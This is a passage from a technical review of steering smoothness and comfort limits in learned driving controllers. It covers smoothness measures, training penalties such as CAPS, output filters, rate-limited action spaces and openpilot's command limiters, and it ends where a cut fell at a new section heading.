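| Drive | Whiteness of output on the road | Whiteness on recordings | Steering error on recordings | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
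| Camera v1 RGB | 65.0°/s | 63.2°/s | 6.3° | 4,232 m |
| LiDAR v1 shifted | 49.8°/s | 64.4°/s | 7.5° | 436 m |
| LiDAR v1 | 60.7°/s | 52.4°/s | 5.9° | 4,221 m |

On the road, "LiDAR v1 shifted" was smoother than "Camera v1 RGB" but needed an intervention about ten times as often. Part of the difference in whiteness may come from the camera network's shorter time step. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two lidar drives, which used the same network at the same rate. Moving the sensor made the network's output smoother and its driving about ten times worse. The whiteness of the realised wheel angle rose only slightly, from 23.0 to 23.7° per second.

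With the sensor moved, the network's whiteness on the recordings rose by 23% and its steering error by 27%. A team that had checked these figures before the drive would have had reason to keep the car off the road, whereas the smoother output during the drive would have been falsely reassuring.

A likely reason is that a displaced sensor can cause a constant steering error. Tampuu and colleagues noticed that cropping the input image one pixel further left or right made the car drive in a different position on the road and struggle with certain turns. A constant error doesn't increase whiteness, because whiteness depends only on changes in steering.

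Other drives fit the expected pattern better. In snow, the three main lidar networks needed far more interventions, and their wheel-angle whiteness rose from 18–23° per second to 38–42° per second. The correlation analysis did not include these drives. A network that used only the lidar's measurement of ambient light reached 168° per second and needed an intervention every 17 m.

A fourth kind of network used only the lidar's distance measurements. It drove more smoothly than any of the three networks did in snow, with a whiteness of 30° per second, but it needed an intervention every 76 m, three to six times as often as they did. A whiteness alarm set at 35° per second would have flagged all three drives in snow but not this one.

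All of these figures are averages over a whole drive. They can help a team choose which network to test next, as Tampuu and colleagues propose. Warning a driver a few seconds before a failure is harder, because the measure has to pick out the dangerous moments within a drive. Tampuu and colleagues did not test whiteness as a live alarm.

### Ratings and degraded networks in a simulator

Jahangirova and colleagues asked which measures agree with people's judgement of how well a car is driving. They searched the literature on human drivers, including studies of drowsiness and phone use, and found 126 measures. They tested 26 of these on a lane-following network called DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. They did not test the steering reversal rate because they excluded measures that need a target value or threshold.

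The car drove around three tracks, controlled by either the original network or a deliberately damaged one. The researchers cut the drives into clips of 10 to 15 s, and 63 people with driving licences rated the clips from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded two questionnaires on which the raters hardly agreed, which left average ratings for 96 videos. Agreement on the remaining questionnaires was only fair, which limits how closely any measure could match the ratings.

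| Measure | Lake | Jungle | Mountain | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Mean steering speed | +0.60 | +0.33* | −0.31 | +0.24 |
| Standard deviation of steering speed | −0.32* | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.12* |
| Standard deviation of steering angle | −0.67 | −0.35* | −0.22* | −0.23 |
| Standard deviation of braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17* | −0.34 |

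*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Mean steering speed correlated positively with rated quality on the lake track and negatively on the mountain track. A threshold tuned on one track would therefore reject the better driving on the other. The measure also may not capture smoothness, because the paper defines steering speed as the change in angle per unit of time and does not mention an absolute value. If speeds keep their sign, left and right movements cancel, and the mean depends only on the difference between the first and last angles in the clip.

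The standard deviation of steering speed is much closer to whiteness. The two are linked by

W² = (standard deviation of steering speed)² + (mean steering speed)²

so they are equal when the mean is zero. This measure had a negative correlation on all three tracks, as one would expect if people dislike jerky steering. With the tracks combined, however, the correlation almost disappeared. One plausible explanation is that a winding track requires more steering from any driver, so differences between the roads hide the differences between good and bad driving. Whiteness is therefore best suited to comparing networks on the same road at the same speed.

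Distance from the lane centre matched the ratings much better than any measure of steering. This is unsurprising, because the raters were watching a car whose task was to follow the middle of the road. A controller that steers smoothly but wrongly also cannot easily score well on this measure.

The researchers then tested whether such measures could detect damaged networks automatically. Two software tools introduced faults into DAVE-2 and a second network, Chauffeur, producing 100 damaged versions. The team excluded the 39 that crashed or crossed a line, leaving networks that were worse but had not obviously failed. It set alarm thresholds using DAVE-2 and tested them on Chauffeur. A damaged network counted as detected if any measure crossed its threshold on at least one section of the track. Some of the results were:

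| Number of measures | Damaged networks detected | Sections with a false alarm on the undamaged network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 33 | 0% |
| 2 | 33 of 33 | 7% |
| 5 | 21 of 33 | 0% |
| 7 | 24 of 33 | 0% |

The combination of seven measures gives the more convincing result, since it detected 73% of the damaged networks without flagging the undamaged one. The result for two measures looks best but is misleading, because one alarm anywhere on the track was enough to count a network as faulty. The undamaged network triggered alarms on two sections, so it would have counted as faulty too.

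The seven measures described braking, speed, acceleration and position in the lane, but not steering. The single measure in the first row, the standard deviation of braking, is a rough indicator of smoothness, and on its own it caught only one network. Adding the car's greatest distance from the lane centre made it possible to catch all 33. The experiment supports monitoring several aspects of driving together, but provides little evidence on whether steering smoothness is a sign of damage.

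### Comparing versions of a network

Changes that improve a network often make its steering smoother and its failures rarer, so it is hard to tell whether smoothness predicts failure independently of other improvements. Chen and colleagues compared eight versions of a steering network. On unfamiliar simulated roads, the mean continuity error fell from 0.68° for the roughest version to 0.27° for the smoothest. On the mountain road, lane departures, which counted as failures, fell from 12.3 to 2.3 per 10 km. But the steering error also fell, from 2.67° to 1.09°, so better accuracy could explain the entire drop in failures.

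Two of the versions allow a slightly fairer comparison, because their steering errors were almost equal:

| Version | Steering error | Mean continuity error | Failures per 10 km, mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without optical flow (motion between images) | 1.30° | 0.37° | 3.3 |
| Without the car's speed and other motion data | 1.32° | 0.45° | 4.1 |

The rougher version failed more often, as it also did on a second unfamiliar road. One pair of networks is very little evidence, and removing the motion data could have caused both the roughness and the failures. Chen and colleagues also report failures on recorded highway driving, but they defined a failure as a full second of steering more than 5° away from the human's, which is another measure of prediction error rather than of how well the network drives.

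More recent results from Ceresini and colleagues suggest the same thing. Their planner starts each plan from a fixed initial guess and refines it in one or more calculation steps. They tested it with one step and with ten, on roads like those it had trained on and on new roads that included motorways.

| Roads and calculation steps | Driven jerk | Episodes with a collision | Episodes entirely within the drivable area |
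|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 1 step | 2.13 m/s³ | 9.25% | 82% |
| New, 1 step | 1.65 m/s³ | 7% | 96% |
| Familiar, 10 steps | 1.32 m/s³ | 3.75% | 93.75% |
| New, 10 steps | 1.19 m/s³ | 2.75% | 98% |

Across all rows, collisions fall as jerk falls, but departures from the drivable area do not follow the same order. The planner drove more smoothly with ten steps on familiar roads than with one step on new roads, yet it left the drivable area more often. The familiar roads had sharper turns, where it tended to cut the corner and then overshoot.

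The link between jerk and collisions may also be indirect. Ceresini and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to aggressive driving by other simulated vehicles, such as rear-ending the planner's car or cutting in too closely. They regard these collisions as largely unavoidable for the planner. Motorways have fewer such encounters and more uniform scenery, which would reduce both collisions and jerk without one causing the other. More calculation steps improved every measure at once, including progress along the route.

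The videos also showed that the car had more difficulty staying in the centre of its lane at motorway speed. The jerk figures did not show this problem, and forward jerk was lower than in town.

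## Building limits and smoothness into the learned controller

Designers can make a learned controller's commands gentler by changing the reward, the training loss or the action space, or by modifying the network's output. Penalties in the reward or loss change what the network tends to do, but it can still issue any command in its range. Restricting the action space removes some commands, some of which might be needed in an emergency.

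| What the designer changes | Example | Can a wild command still reach the actuators? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A penalty on jerk | Yes, if it earns more than it costs | The network learns to do too little |
| Training loss | A penalty on differences between commands | Yes, but it becomes less likely | Slow reactions where a sudden one is needed |
| Action space | Steering rate instead of angle, or a set of comfortable commands | Only within the bounds | No emergency manoeuvre beyond the bounds |
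| Output | A filter after the network | Yes, in weakened form | A delay that the network did not train with |

### Penalties in the reward

A penalty in the reward discourages harsh driving but doesn't prevent it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give the example of Gigaflow, a driving system whose reward penalises harsh acceleration and jerk. They point out that the best policy under such a reward still exceeds the comfort limits whenever an evasive manoeuvre gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

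The reward in Xiaomi's *DriveZero* penalizes a collision far more than a moment of discomfort. At each step, software scores the driving from 0 to 1 on six criteria, including comfort. It multiplies the six scores and divides the product by 110, the number of steps in a training episode. A step with a comfort score of zero therefore loses at most 1/110 of a point, whereas a collision loses a full point. If later rewards counted as much as immediate ones, avoiding one collision would justify 110 such steps, or 22 s of the harshest driving the action space allows. These priorities are sensible, but they mean that the comfort score cannot rule out any particular command.

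The weight of a smoothness penalty is also hard to set. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) warns that if the weight is too high, a two-legged robot may learn to stand still instead of jumping. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that penalties on changes in the command can increase oscillation when rewards are rare. Mysore and colleagues see the underlying problem as that a penalty on twitching affects the network's weights only indirectly, through a learned estimate of future reward.

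### CAPS

Mysore and colleagues' alternative is CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, which puts the penalty in the training loss. A network's commands are a known function of its weights, so training can calculate directly how to change the weights to bring two commands closer together. Training maximises

J_CAPS = J − λT · LT − λS · LS

where J is the original objective, and λT and λS set the strength of two penalties:

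LT = distance between π(s) and π(next s)

LS = distance between π(s) and π(s + noise)

Here π(s) is the network's command in state s. The temporal penalty, LT, compares commands at successive steps. If the network steers the example car 2° to the left at one step and 1° to the right at the next, LT is 3°. The spatial penalty, LS, compares the commands for two nearly identical inputs. For example, if training software shifts the measured lane position by 5 cm and the command changes from 2° to 2.5°, LS is 0.5°. A network with a low LS reacts little to sensor noise.

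Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a four-rotor drone whose network had to make it rotate at the rates a pilot requested. They compared it with Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller with a heavily engineered reward, and with a conventional PID controller. They also trained networks with only one of the two penalties. Sm is their frequency-weighted smoothness score, and lower values are smoother.

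| Controller | Sm in simulation (×10⁻³) | Sm in flight (×10⁻³) | Tracking error in flight | Current in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.29 | 0.4 | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A |
| Neuroflight | 3.23 | 4.3 | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A |
| Temporal penalty only | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.82°/s | 7.59 A |
| Spatial penalty only | 0.021 | 0.37 | 14.85°/s | 4.59 A |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 0.021 | 0.16 | 9.28°/s | 4.86 A |

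The CAPS networks used 79% less current than Neuroflight and had a 96% lower Sm. Their tracking error was 79% higher, at 9.28°/s instead of 5.19°/s, but the team considered this acceptable for flying. The PID controller tracked the pilot's requests most accurately and had a tenth of Neuroflight's Sm, so accurate control of this drone did not require rough commands.

The CAPS networks' Sm was about eight times higher in flight than in simulation. For networks trained with only one penalty, it was roughly twenty times higher. The networks with only the temporal penalty were five times smoother than the PID controller in simulation, but almost three times rougher than it in flight. Ranking controllers by their smoothness in simulation can therefore give the wrong order.

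The comparison with Neuroflight does not isolate the effect of CAPS, because the CAPS networks were also trained with a simpler reward. On the other hand, the CAPS figures are averages over ten separately trained networks, all fit to fly, while the Neuroflight figures come from its best network. Most other networks trained with the Neuroflight method did not transfer well to the real drone.

### Later variants of CAPS

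CAPS penalises a necessary change of steering as much as a pointless one. A steering angle that goes 0°, 2°, 4° at the start of a bend has the same temporal penalty as one that goes 0°, 2°, 0°. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes Grad-CAPS, which penalises the difference between one change and the next. The changes are 2° and 2° in the first sequence, a difference of zero, and 2° and −2° in the second, a difference of 4°. A network could also lower this penalty by making all its changes smaller, so Grad-CAPS gives more weight to sequences that end close to where they began.

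In a simple test, Lee and colleagues had networks follow a moving target along a cosine wave:

| Training | Reward (closer to zero is better) | Average change between commands |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | −16.6 | 0.29 |
| CAPS | −20.7 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAPS | −14.2 | 0.17 |

The smoothest network, trained here with only the temporal penalty of CAPS, followed the target worst.

Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, adapted CAPS to a 1/18-scale car that steers from camera images. With constant penalties, the car did not slow down or turn sharply enough in tight bends. The researchers therefore multiplied both penalties by

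√(speed · reward)

with speed and reward each scaled to between 0 and 1. The factor is 1 when the car is fast and driving well. If either value drops to 0.1, the factor falls to 0.32, which leaves the network freer to change its command.

| | No smoothing | Constant penalties | Adaptive penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed in simulation | 59% | 87% | 95% |
| Runs completed on a real track | 47% | 60% | 73% |
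| Steering Sm in simulation | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.058 |

Each network was run 100 times in simulation but only 15 times on the real track, where the number of completed runs rose from 7 to 11. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26 in Fisher's exact test).

Smoother steering may not be the main reason for the improvement in simulation either, because Sm fell by only about 17% while the share of failed runs fell from 41% to 5%. For images, Cao and colleagues replaced the random noise in the spatial penalty with altered images. In a separate test of this penalty alone, shifting, rotating or scaling the images raised the completion rate from 59% to 83%, while adding specks or changing the brightness, contrast or sharpness raised it only to 60%. With the temporal penalty alone, the rate was 65%. A shifted or rotated image resembles what the car would see from a slightly different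 position, so the spatial penalty may have helped mainly by teaching the network to handle such positions.

Random noise can also produce states that never occur in practice. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, instead treat two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. During training, their network predicts its next command from the previous state, and a penalty pulls the actual command towards that prediction. They combine this with the zigzag penalty from Grad-CAPS.

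Ahn and colleagues drop the spatial penalty altogether. Suppose two different states u and v can both lead to the same next state w. The temporal penalty pulls the commands for u and v towards the command for w, and therefore towards each other. For all states that lead to w,

average of |π(u) − π(w)|² = ½ · average of |π(u) − π(v)|² + |average of π(u) − π(w)|²

The last term cannot be negative, so the average squared difference between the commands for u and v is at most twice the temporal penalty. This bound limits sensitivity to sensor noise only if similar states tend to share next states, an assumption the researchers tested by experiment.

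Their method, CATS, also increases the penalty steadily from zero during training, so that the network can learn the task before it has to be smooth. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with the common algorithm PPO, CATS achieved a reward of 2,973 and an Sm of 0.127, compared with 1,873 and 1.222 for CAPS. On a simulated lunar lander with the same algorithm, Sm fell only from 0.209 to 0.194. None of the five simulated tasks involved a car.

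Smoothness penalties in the loss can also replace those in the reward. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid robot's network produced much more high-frequency jitter when its reward had no smoothness penalties. Adding CAPS or Grad-CAPS to the loss reduced the jitter to nearly the level achieved with reward penalties. The robot tracked the intended movements most accurately with CAPS, while Grad-CAPS suppressed the jitter more.

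### Filtering the output

A filter looks like a simpler solution because it needs no retraining. The usual choice is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. A common form is

filtered command = β · previous filtered command + (1 − β) · new command

With β = 0.8 and the example car's control step of 0.1 s, smoothing shrinks commands that alternate between 10° left and 10° right to about 1.1° either way. But it also delays real steering changes. The smoothed command takes about 0.45 s to get 63% of the way to a new angle, and a car at 30 m/s travels 13 m in that time.

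This delay can destabilise a controller that worked well without it. In Mysore and colleagues' one-number task, the ideal action equals the error, so it reaches the goal in one step. Suppose a filter replaces each action with the average of the last five, starting from an error of 1 and four earlier actions of zero. The error falls to 0.8, then 0.44, then about zero. The average still contains the earlier large actions, so the position overshoots and the error reaches −0.81. The error then swings to 0.84 and −0.88, and the swings keep growing. With an average of four actions, the oscillation would die out.

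When Mysore and colleagues filtered the output of a trained network on this task, two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. They suggest that the network had learned how the system responds without a filter and overcompensated when the response changed. They had tuned the filters for a PID controller, so a network might do better with a filter chosen for it. The five-step example shows that a simple proportional controller can fail in the same way.

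Slower steering has a similar effect to a filter. Oksanen trained a small tractor-steering network in a simulation with a dead time and lag of 0.2 s each, where its average tracking error was below 1.4 cm. When the simulated tractor had the real tractor's longer dead time and lag, and a slightly longer wheelbase, the network failed on 352 of 512 paths. Scaling its output up or down still left at least 170 failures. The repairs that worked changed how strongly the network reacted to the tractor's position relative to the steering angle.

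Training with the filter in place lets the network learn to allow for the delay, but the vehicle's motion then also depends on the filter's stored value. Unless the network receives that value or its own recent commands, the same inputs can lead to different results. Mysore and colleagues found that this could prevent learning. Adding past states to the inputs helped on simple tasks but not on the drone.

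Other researchers have had more success with filters. The network in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* trained with a filter that weakened changes faster than 4 Hz, and it did not learn to jump as well without the filter. The robot could still oscillate as a whole, so the reward also included a smoothness term. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which controls a pole balanced on a moving cart, also puts a filter in the training simulation and describes it as critical for protecting the laboratory equipment.

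Even a filter added after training sometimes helps. The network in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) controls a skid-steer loader, a small construction vehicle, and can balance it with its front end in the air. It worked on the real machine without a filter, but a filter with β = 0.8 improved its behaviour. A filter delays the commands, so whether it helps depends on how much delay the whole system can tolerate. For a car, this has to be tested at the highest speed it will drive, because it travels farther during the delay at higher speeds.

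### Commanding steering rate or jerk

Commanding steering rate or jerk prevents sudden jumps in steering angle or acceleration. *DriveZero*, from September 2026, uses both. Its reinforcement-learning network chooses a forward jerk between −8 and 5 m/s³ and a steering rate of up to 0.8 rad/s either way. A further rule limits positive jerk to 1 m/s³ while the car is not braking, and acceleration cannot exceed 4 m/s². The network trains in a simulator with an actuator lag of 0.2 s for acceleration and 0.05 s for steering.

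Training draws commands from the network's Beta distributions. Each distribution has a single peak inside the permitted range, which avoids giving too much weight to the extremes. After training, the network uses the peak as its command.

These bounds do not keep the car within the comfort envelope, so any restraint at high speed has to come from the reward. In training, the network issues a command every 0.2 s, and the front wheels can turn by up to 9° in that time. At 30 m/s, turning them that far from straight ahead would give the simulated car a lateral acceleration of about 47 m/s², over five times what the example car's tyres can hold.

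The network nevertheless passed nuPlan's comfort test in 96 to 99% of scenarios. It did much worse on NAVSIM's extended comfort test, which compares successive plans. In the two stages of a difficult set of scenes, its pass rates were 18% and 11%, compared with 79% and 76% for LTF, a planner trained on human driving. Limiting how fast the steering and acceleration can change within a plan evidently does not keep successive plans consistent.

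Yet LTF's overall score was 25.1, compared with 55.6 for Xiaomi's network, which avoided collisions and stayed within the drivable area more often. Part of this advantage comes from Xiaomi's network receiving the exact positions of the road and other vehicles, while LTF worked from camera images. Xiaomi has also deployed its network on a small fleet of cars, using the cars' own perception systems, and demonstrated it on a crowded city road.

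Rate limits can make learning harder. Oksanen describes a 2024 study by Merton and colleagues in which training a simulated student race car took longer when the steering angle's rate of change was limited. With a limit of 90° per second, training did not converge. But in a 2019 study by Folkers and colleagues, a network that commanded steering rate learned successfully and later drove a real car.

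### Comfort limits that change with speed

No fixed range of steering rates suits every speed, because lateral jerk grows with the square of speed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore recalculate the permitted commands at every step. They tested this in PufferDrive, a simulator that shows traffic from above and uses scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

The network chooses from a grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates. Before each choice, the software works out which combinations would keep the car's realised motion within the comfort envelope:

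1. It takes the current forward and lateral acceleration and calculates the range that each can reach in one step without exceeding its acceleration or jerk limit.
2. It converts the lateral range into a range of steering rates, using the bicycle model in reverse, and removes any rate that the steering cannot deliver.
3. It tests 17 steering rates in this range. For each one, it calculates which forward accelerations are allowed, because a change of speed also changes the lateral acceleration.
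4. It fits a rectangle inside the set of allowed combinations, so that any steering rate in the rectangle can go with any acceleration in it. If the previous command is still allowed, the rectangle has to include it.

The simplest way to use this rectangle is to clip the network's command to its edges. But when the rectangle is small, many different commands are clipped to the same value, which the researchers call grid collapse. Suppose the example car is travelling straight ahead, its lateral jerk limit is 5 m/s³, and the 13 steering rates are evenly spaced between −46° and 46° per second.

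| Speed | Permitted steering rate | Different steering commands left after clipping | Spacing if all 13 fit the permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 32°/s either way | 11 | 5.3°/s |
| 10 m/s | 8.0°/s either way | 5 | 1.3°/s |
| 20 m/s | 2.0°/s either way | 3 | 0.33°/s |
| 30 m/s | 0.9°/s either way | 3 | 0.15°/s |

At 20 m/s, the network's 13 choices have only three distinct effects: steering left at the limit, steering right at the limit or holding the wheels still.

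Adaptive re-discretisation instead spreads all 13 steering rates and all 7 accelerations across the permitted rectangle. The outermost choices correspond to its edges, and the middle one repeats the car's previous action if that is still allowed. The choices all remain distinct, but the steering rates and accelerations they represent change from step to step, so the network also receives the previous action and the rectangle's four edges as inputs. The clipped version receives the same inputs to make the comparison fair.

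### What the limits cost

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained networks on 80,000 scenarios and tested them on 10,000 others. Each scenario lasted 9.1 s, and the network controlled every vehicle in it. The reward was based on simple terms such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The researchers compared six action models, training each three times for 2 billion steps:

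| Action model | What the network commands | Comfort limits |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Acceleration and steering rate | None |
| Classic (steer angle) | Acceleration and steering angle | None |
| Jerk | Forward and lateral jerk | On acceleration, but not fully on jerk |
| Jerk (bounded grid) | Forward and lateral jerk from a smaller fixed grid | On both |
| Clipped Classic | Acceleration and steering rate, clipped at each step | On both |
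| Adaptive Classic | Acceleration and steering rate, re-spaced at each step | On both |

The two unlimited Classic models left even the aggressive comfort envelope on well over a quarter of their steps. The worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. With clipping or adaptive re-discretisation, violations almost disappeared, and the worst excess was 0.26% of the limit. But more vehicles also failed to reach their goal:

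| Action model | Comfort profile | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Classic (steer angle) | None | 98.79% | 0.49% | 0.27% |
| Jerk | None | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk (bounded grid) | Aggressive | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Clipped Classic | Aggressive | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Adaptive Classic | Aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
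| Jerk (bounded grid) | Normal | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
| Clipped Classic | Normal | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Adaptive Classic | Normal | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The researchers conclude that the limits reduce performance only slightly, since the adaptive model reached its goal only about two percentage points less often than Classic. They attribute the unlimited models' higher scores to a permissive simulator. A jerk 46 times the limit supports this explanation, because avoiding a collision that way in simulation is not evidence that the network could do so in a real car.

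With the limits in place, collisions more than tripled, from 0.48% to 1.65%, and departures from the road nearly tripled. Together these increases account for 1.63 of the 1.85 percentage points lost in goal completion, so late arrivals explain little of the loss.

Some of these extra collisions may have been avoidable in a real car, which can brake harder than even the aggressive profile allows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues respond that developers can choose a looser profile if they want a wider margin. But their experiment has no model limited only by grip and actuator speed, so it cannot separate the collisions that the unlimited networks avoided through impossible manoeuvres from those that a real emergency manoeuvre would also have avoided.

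Changing the action space may affect collisions by making control harder to learn, as well as by forbidding some manoeuvres. The Jerk model without a comfort profile broke the jerk limits more than Classic did, yet it collided more than twice as often. Its acceleration limits may have prevented hard braking, or jerk commands may have been harder to learn. The limits also applied to every vehicle in the scene, so the results do not show how one limited car would fare among human drivers who can still brake hard.

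The limits also did not make the driving gentle. The adaptive model's forward acceleration was in the aggressive band, beyond the normal profile, on about 74% of steps. Its reward included little incentive to stay further inside the limits. The researchers recommend combining hard limits with a reward that encourages gentler driving within them.

Avoiding grid collapse helped only a little. With the aggressive profile, the adaptive and clipped models' collision rates differed by no more than the variation between training runs. With the normal profile, where the permitted range is narrower and grid collapse should matter more, the clipped model had the lower collision rate (2.12% against 2.27%), a gap several times the variation between runs. But the adaptive model left the road less often and reached its goal slightly more often with both profiles, so finer steering control seems to have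 helped it follow the road but not avoid other vehicles.

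## Command limiters and safety monitors in the vehicle

Engineers can protect a car from a bad command without changing the network that issued it. They can put a limiter after the network, or add a separate safety monitor that watches the road and can apply the brakes. Limiters are simple and easy to test, but they respond only to commands that are too large, too sudden or inconsistent with other readings. A monitor can also respond when the network fails to respond to an obstacle, but it needs its own sensors and rules.

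### Clipping and rejecting commands

Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 m/s with its front wheels at 1°. Its limiter allows a steering angle of at most 1.6°, the limit of grip, and lets the angle change by at most 0.9° per second, which keeps lateral jerk to 5 m/s³. If the network commands 10°, the range limit reduces this to 1.6°, and the rate limit then reduces it to 1.09° for the next 0.1 s step.

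Clipping delays the effect of a persistent bad command but does not prevent it. If the network keeps commanding 10°, the wheels reach 1.6° after about 0.7 s, which puts the car at the limit of grip. To keep lateral acceleration within 3 m/s² at this speed, the limiter would have to cap the wheel angle at 0.5°.

A plausibility check compares a command or sensor reading with other information and rejects it if the two are inconsistent. In openpilot's limits for Ford cars, for example, two separate speed readings may differ by at most 2 m/s. Above 10 m/s, the requested curvature may also differ from the curvature the car is already driving by at most 0.002 per metre. At 30 m/s, that is a difference in lateral acceleration of 1.8 m/s², whereas the fixed curvature cap of 0.02 per metre would allow a lateral acceleration of 18 m/s².

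Speed readings deserve this check because other limits depend on them. Carmakers' steering units usually allow driver-assistance software less torque at high speed. On a closed airstrip, comma.ai's engineers once bypassed that protection in a Toyota Prius by making the steering unit behave as though the car were parking. The car then steered so violently that one of them expected it to roll over.

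After rejecting a command, the software still has to choose a response. If it drops the steering torque to zero in a bend, the car drifts toward the outside of the lane. In 2018 comma.ai asked developers to ensure the driver had at least one second to react. If the wheels straightened at once, the example car would meet that requirement only in bends with a lateral acceleration below 1.7 m/s². At 3 m/s² it would reach the lane line in 0.75 s.

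### The limits in openpilot

openpilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. Its documentation, in a page titled *Safety*, sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. To meet the second, comma.ai follows two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. It translates their lateral limits into 0.9 s of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m sideways.

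At a steady lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the example car, with 0.85 m to spare on each side, would reach the lane line in a little over 0.8 s. That is less than the one second that comma.ai asked for in 2018 in the case of a completely wrong steering command.

The main software clips the commands, and a separate circuit board called the panda, which connects openpilot to the car's data network, checks them again. The panda lets control messages through only while cruise control is on, and blocks them as soon as the driver presses the brake pedal. comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* argues that openpilot's functional safety (its protection against malfunctions) therefore does not depend on the neural network. Users may change the driving model, but comma.ai asks them not to change the panda's code or the driver monitoring.

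The limits below applied to Toyota cars that accept torque requests, in a version from around 2024. Torque is in the units of the car's own steering messages, not newton metres.

| Limit | Value | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | 1,500 units | Steering that the driver cannot easily overpower |
| Increase in torque | 15 units per 0.01 s, so 1.0 s from zero to the maximum | A sudden swerve |
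| Decrease in torque | 25 units per 0.01 s, so 0.6 s from the maximum to zero | A sudden loss of steering in a bend |
| Gap between requested and measured motor torque | 350 units | A request that runs far ahead of what the motor delivers |
| Acceleration | 2 m/s² (the main software stops at 1.5) | Surging forward |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | Hard braking for no reason |

The limit on decreasing torque also helps avoid faults, since the RAV4's steering system reports one if the torque changes by 45 units or more in one step. The limit on the gap works much like anti-windup because it stops the request from continuing to grow when the motor is not delivering the torque.

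Newer Toyotas accept a steering angle instead, and openpilot limits how fast that angle can change. At 75 mph (34 m/s), the steering wheel may turn 7.5° per second away from the centre and 13° per second back towards it. comma.ai estimates the resulting lateral jerk at 2.0 and 3.5 m/s³. The kinematic bicycle model gives about twice as much, probably because comma.ai's estimate allows for tyre slip. openpilot permits higher rates at low speed, but comma.ai estimates that even those would produce less than 5 m/s³ at 75 mph.

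These rates fall as speed rises, but not in inverse proportion to its square, so the permitted jerk varies with speed. In 2025, comma.ai introduced a scheme for Tesla cars in *openpilot 0.9.9* that sets the same maximum lateral acceleration and jerk at every speed. It planned to move its other angle-controlled cars to the same scheme.

Developers who adapt openpilot to a new car test the command limits on a closed track by driving straight ahead and using a switch to command maximum steering. They check that the driver has at least a second before the car crosses the lane markings, and repeat the test at different speeds. In another test, they command maximum braking and check that the deceleration stays within 3.5 m/s². The results apply to any network, because the tests replace the network's command with the worst one available.

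### Effects on logs and training

A limiter can remove the evidence of a bad command. Suppose a network in the example car alternates between 10° left and 10° right at every step, and a limiter lets the angle change by at most 1° per step. The whiteness of the commands is 200° per second before the limiter and 10° per second after it. The second value is the same as for a steady turn into a bend, so an engineer who sees only the limited signal has no reason to suspect the network.

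The solution is to log both the request before clipping and the command that reaches the actuator. comma.ai's dataset *commaSteeringControl* (2023), about 12,500 hours of driving with openpilot engaged, contains the steering torque both before and after rate limiting. It recommends the rate-limited torque for modelling how a car responds, which makes sense because the car receives that torque. The torque before rate limiting is more useful for judging the controller.

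Even the earlier signal in this dataset ranges only from −1 to 1. It can reveal a request that changes too fast, but two requests that exceed the maximum by different amounts would look identical. The dataset also includes the lateral acceleration the planner requested, which has no such bound and can help tell them apart.

A log of requests does not show how the network would have driven without the limiter, because the limiter changes the car's motion and therefore the network's next input. If the car is not turning enough, the network may repeat or increase its request, so one bad decision can appear as a long series of clipped commands. Counting separate episodes of clipping as well as clipped steps reduces this problem.

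Adding a limiter after training causes a different problem, because the car no longer responds as it did during training. At 10 m/s, the example car needs a front-wheel angle of 2° to follow a bend of 80 m radius, which is 30° at the steering wheel with a 15:1 steering ratio. On Toyotas, openpilot limits the steering wheel to about 13° per second at this speed, so it takes 2.3 s to reach that angle, and the car travels 23 m in that time. A network trained with instant steering might start to turn only where the bend begins, and the example car would then cross the lane line after about 13 m.

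comma.ai's driving model has to allow for delay too. *openpilot 0.9.9* added a program that estimates each car's steering delay during driving, including computing time, actuator delay and the gradual response of the steering. The delay varies even between cars of the same model. A single figure cannot fully describe a rate limit, however, because large commands take longer to carry out than small ones. Training with the limiter in the simulator exposes the network to both.

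### Crashes into stopped vehicles

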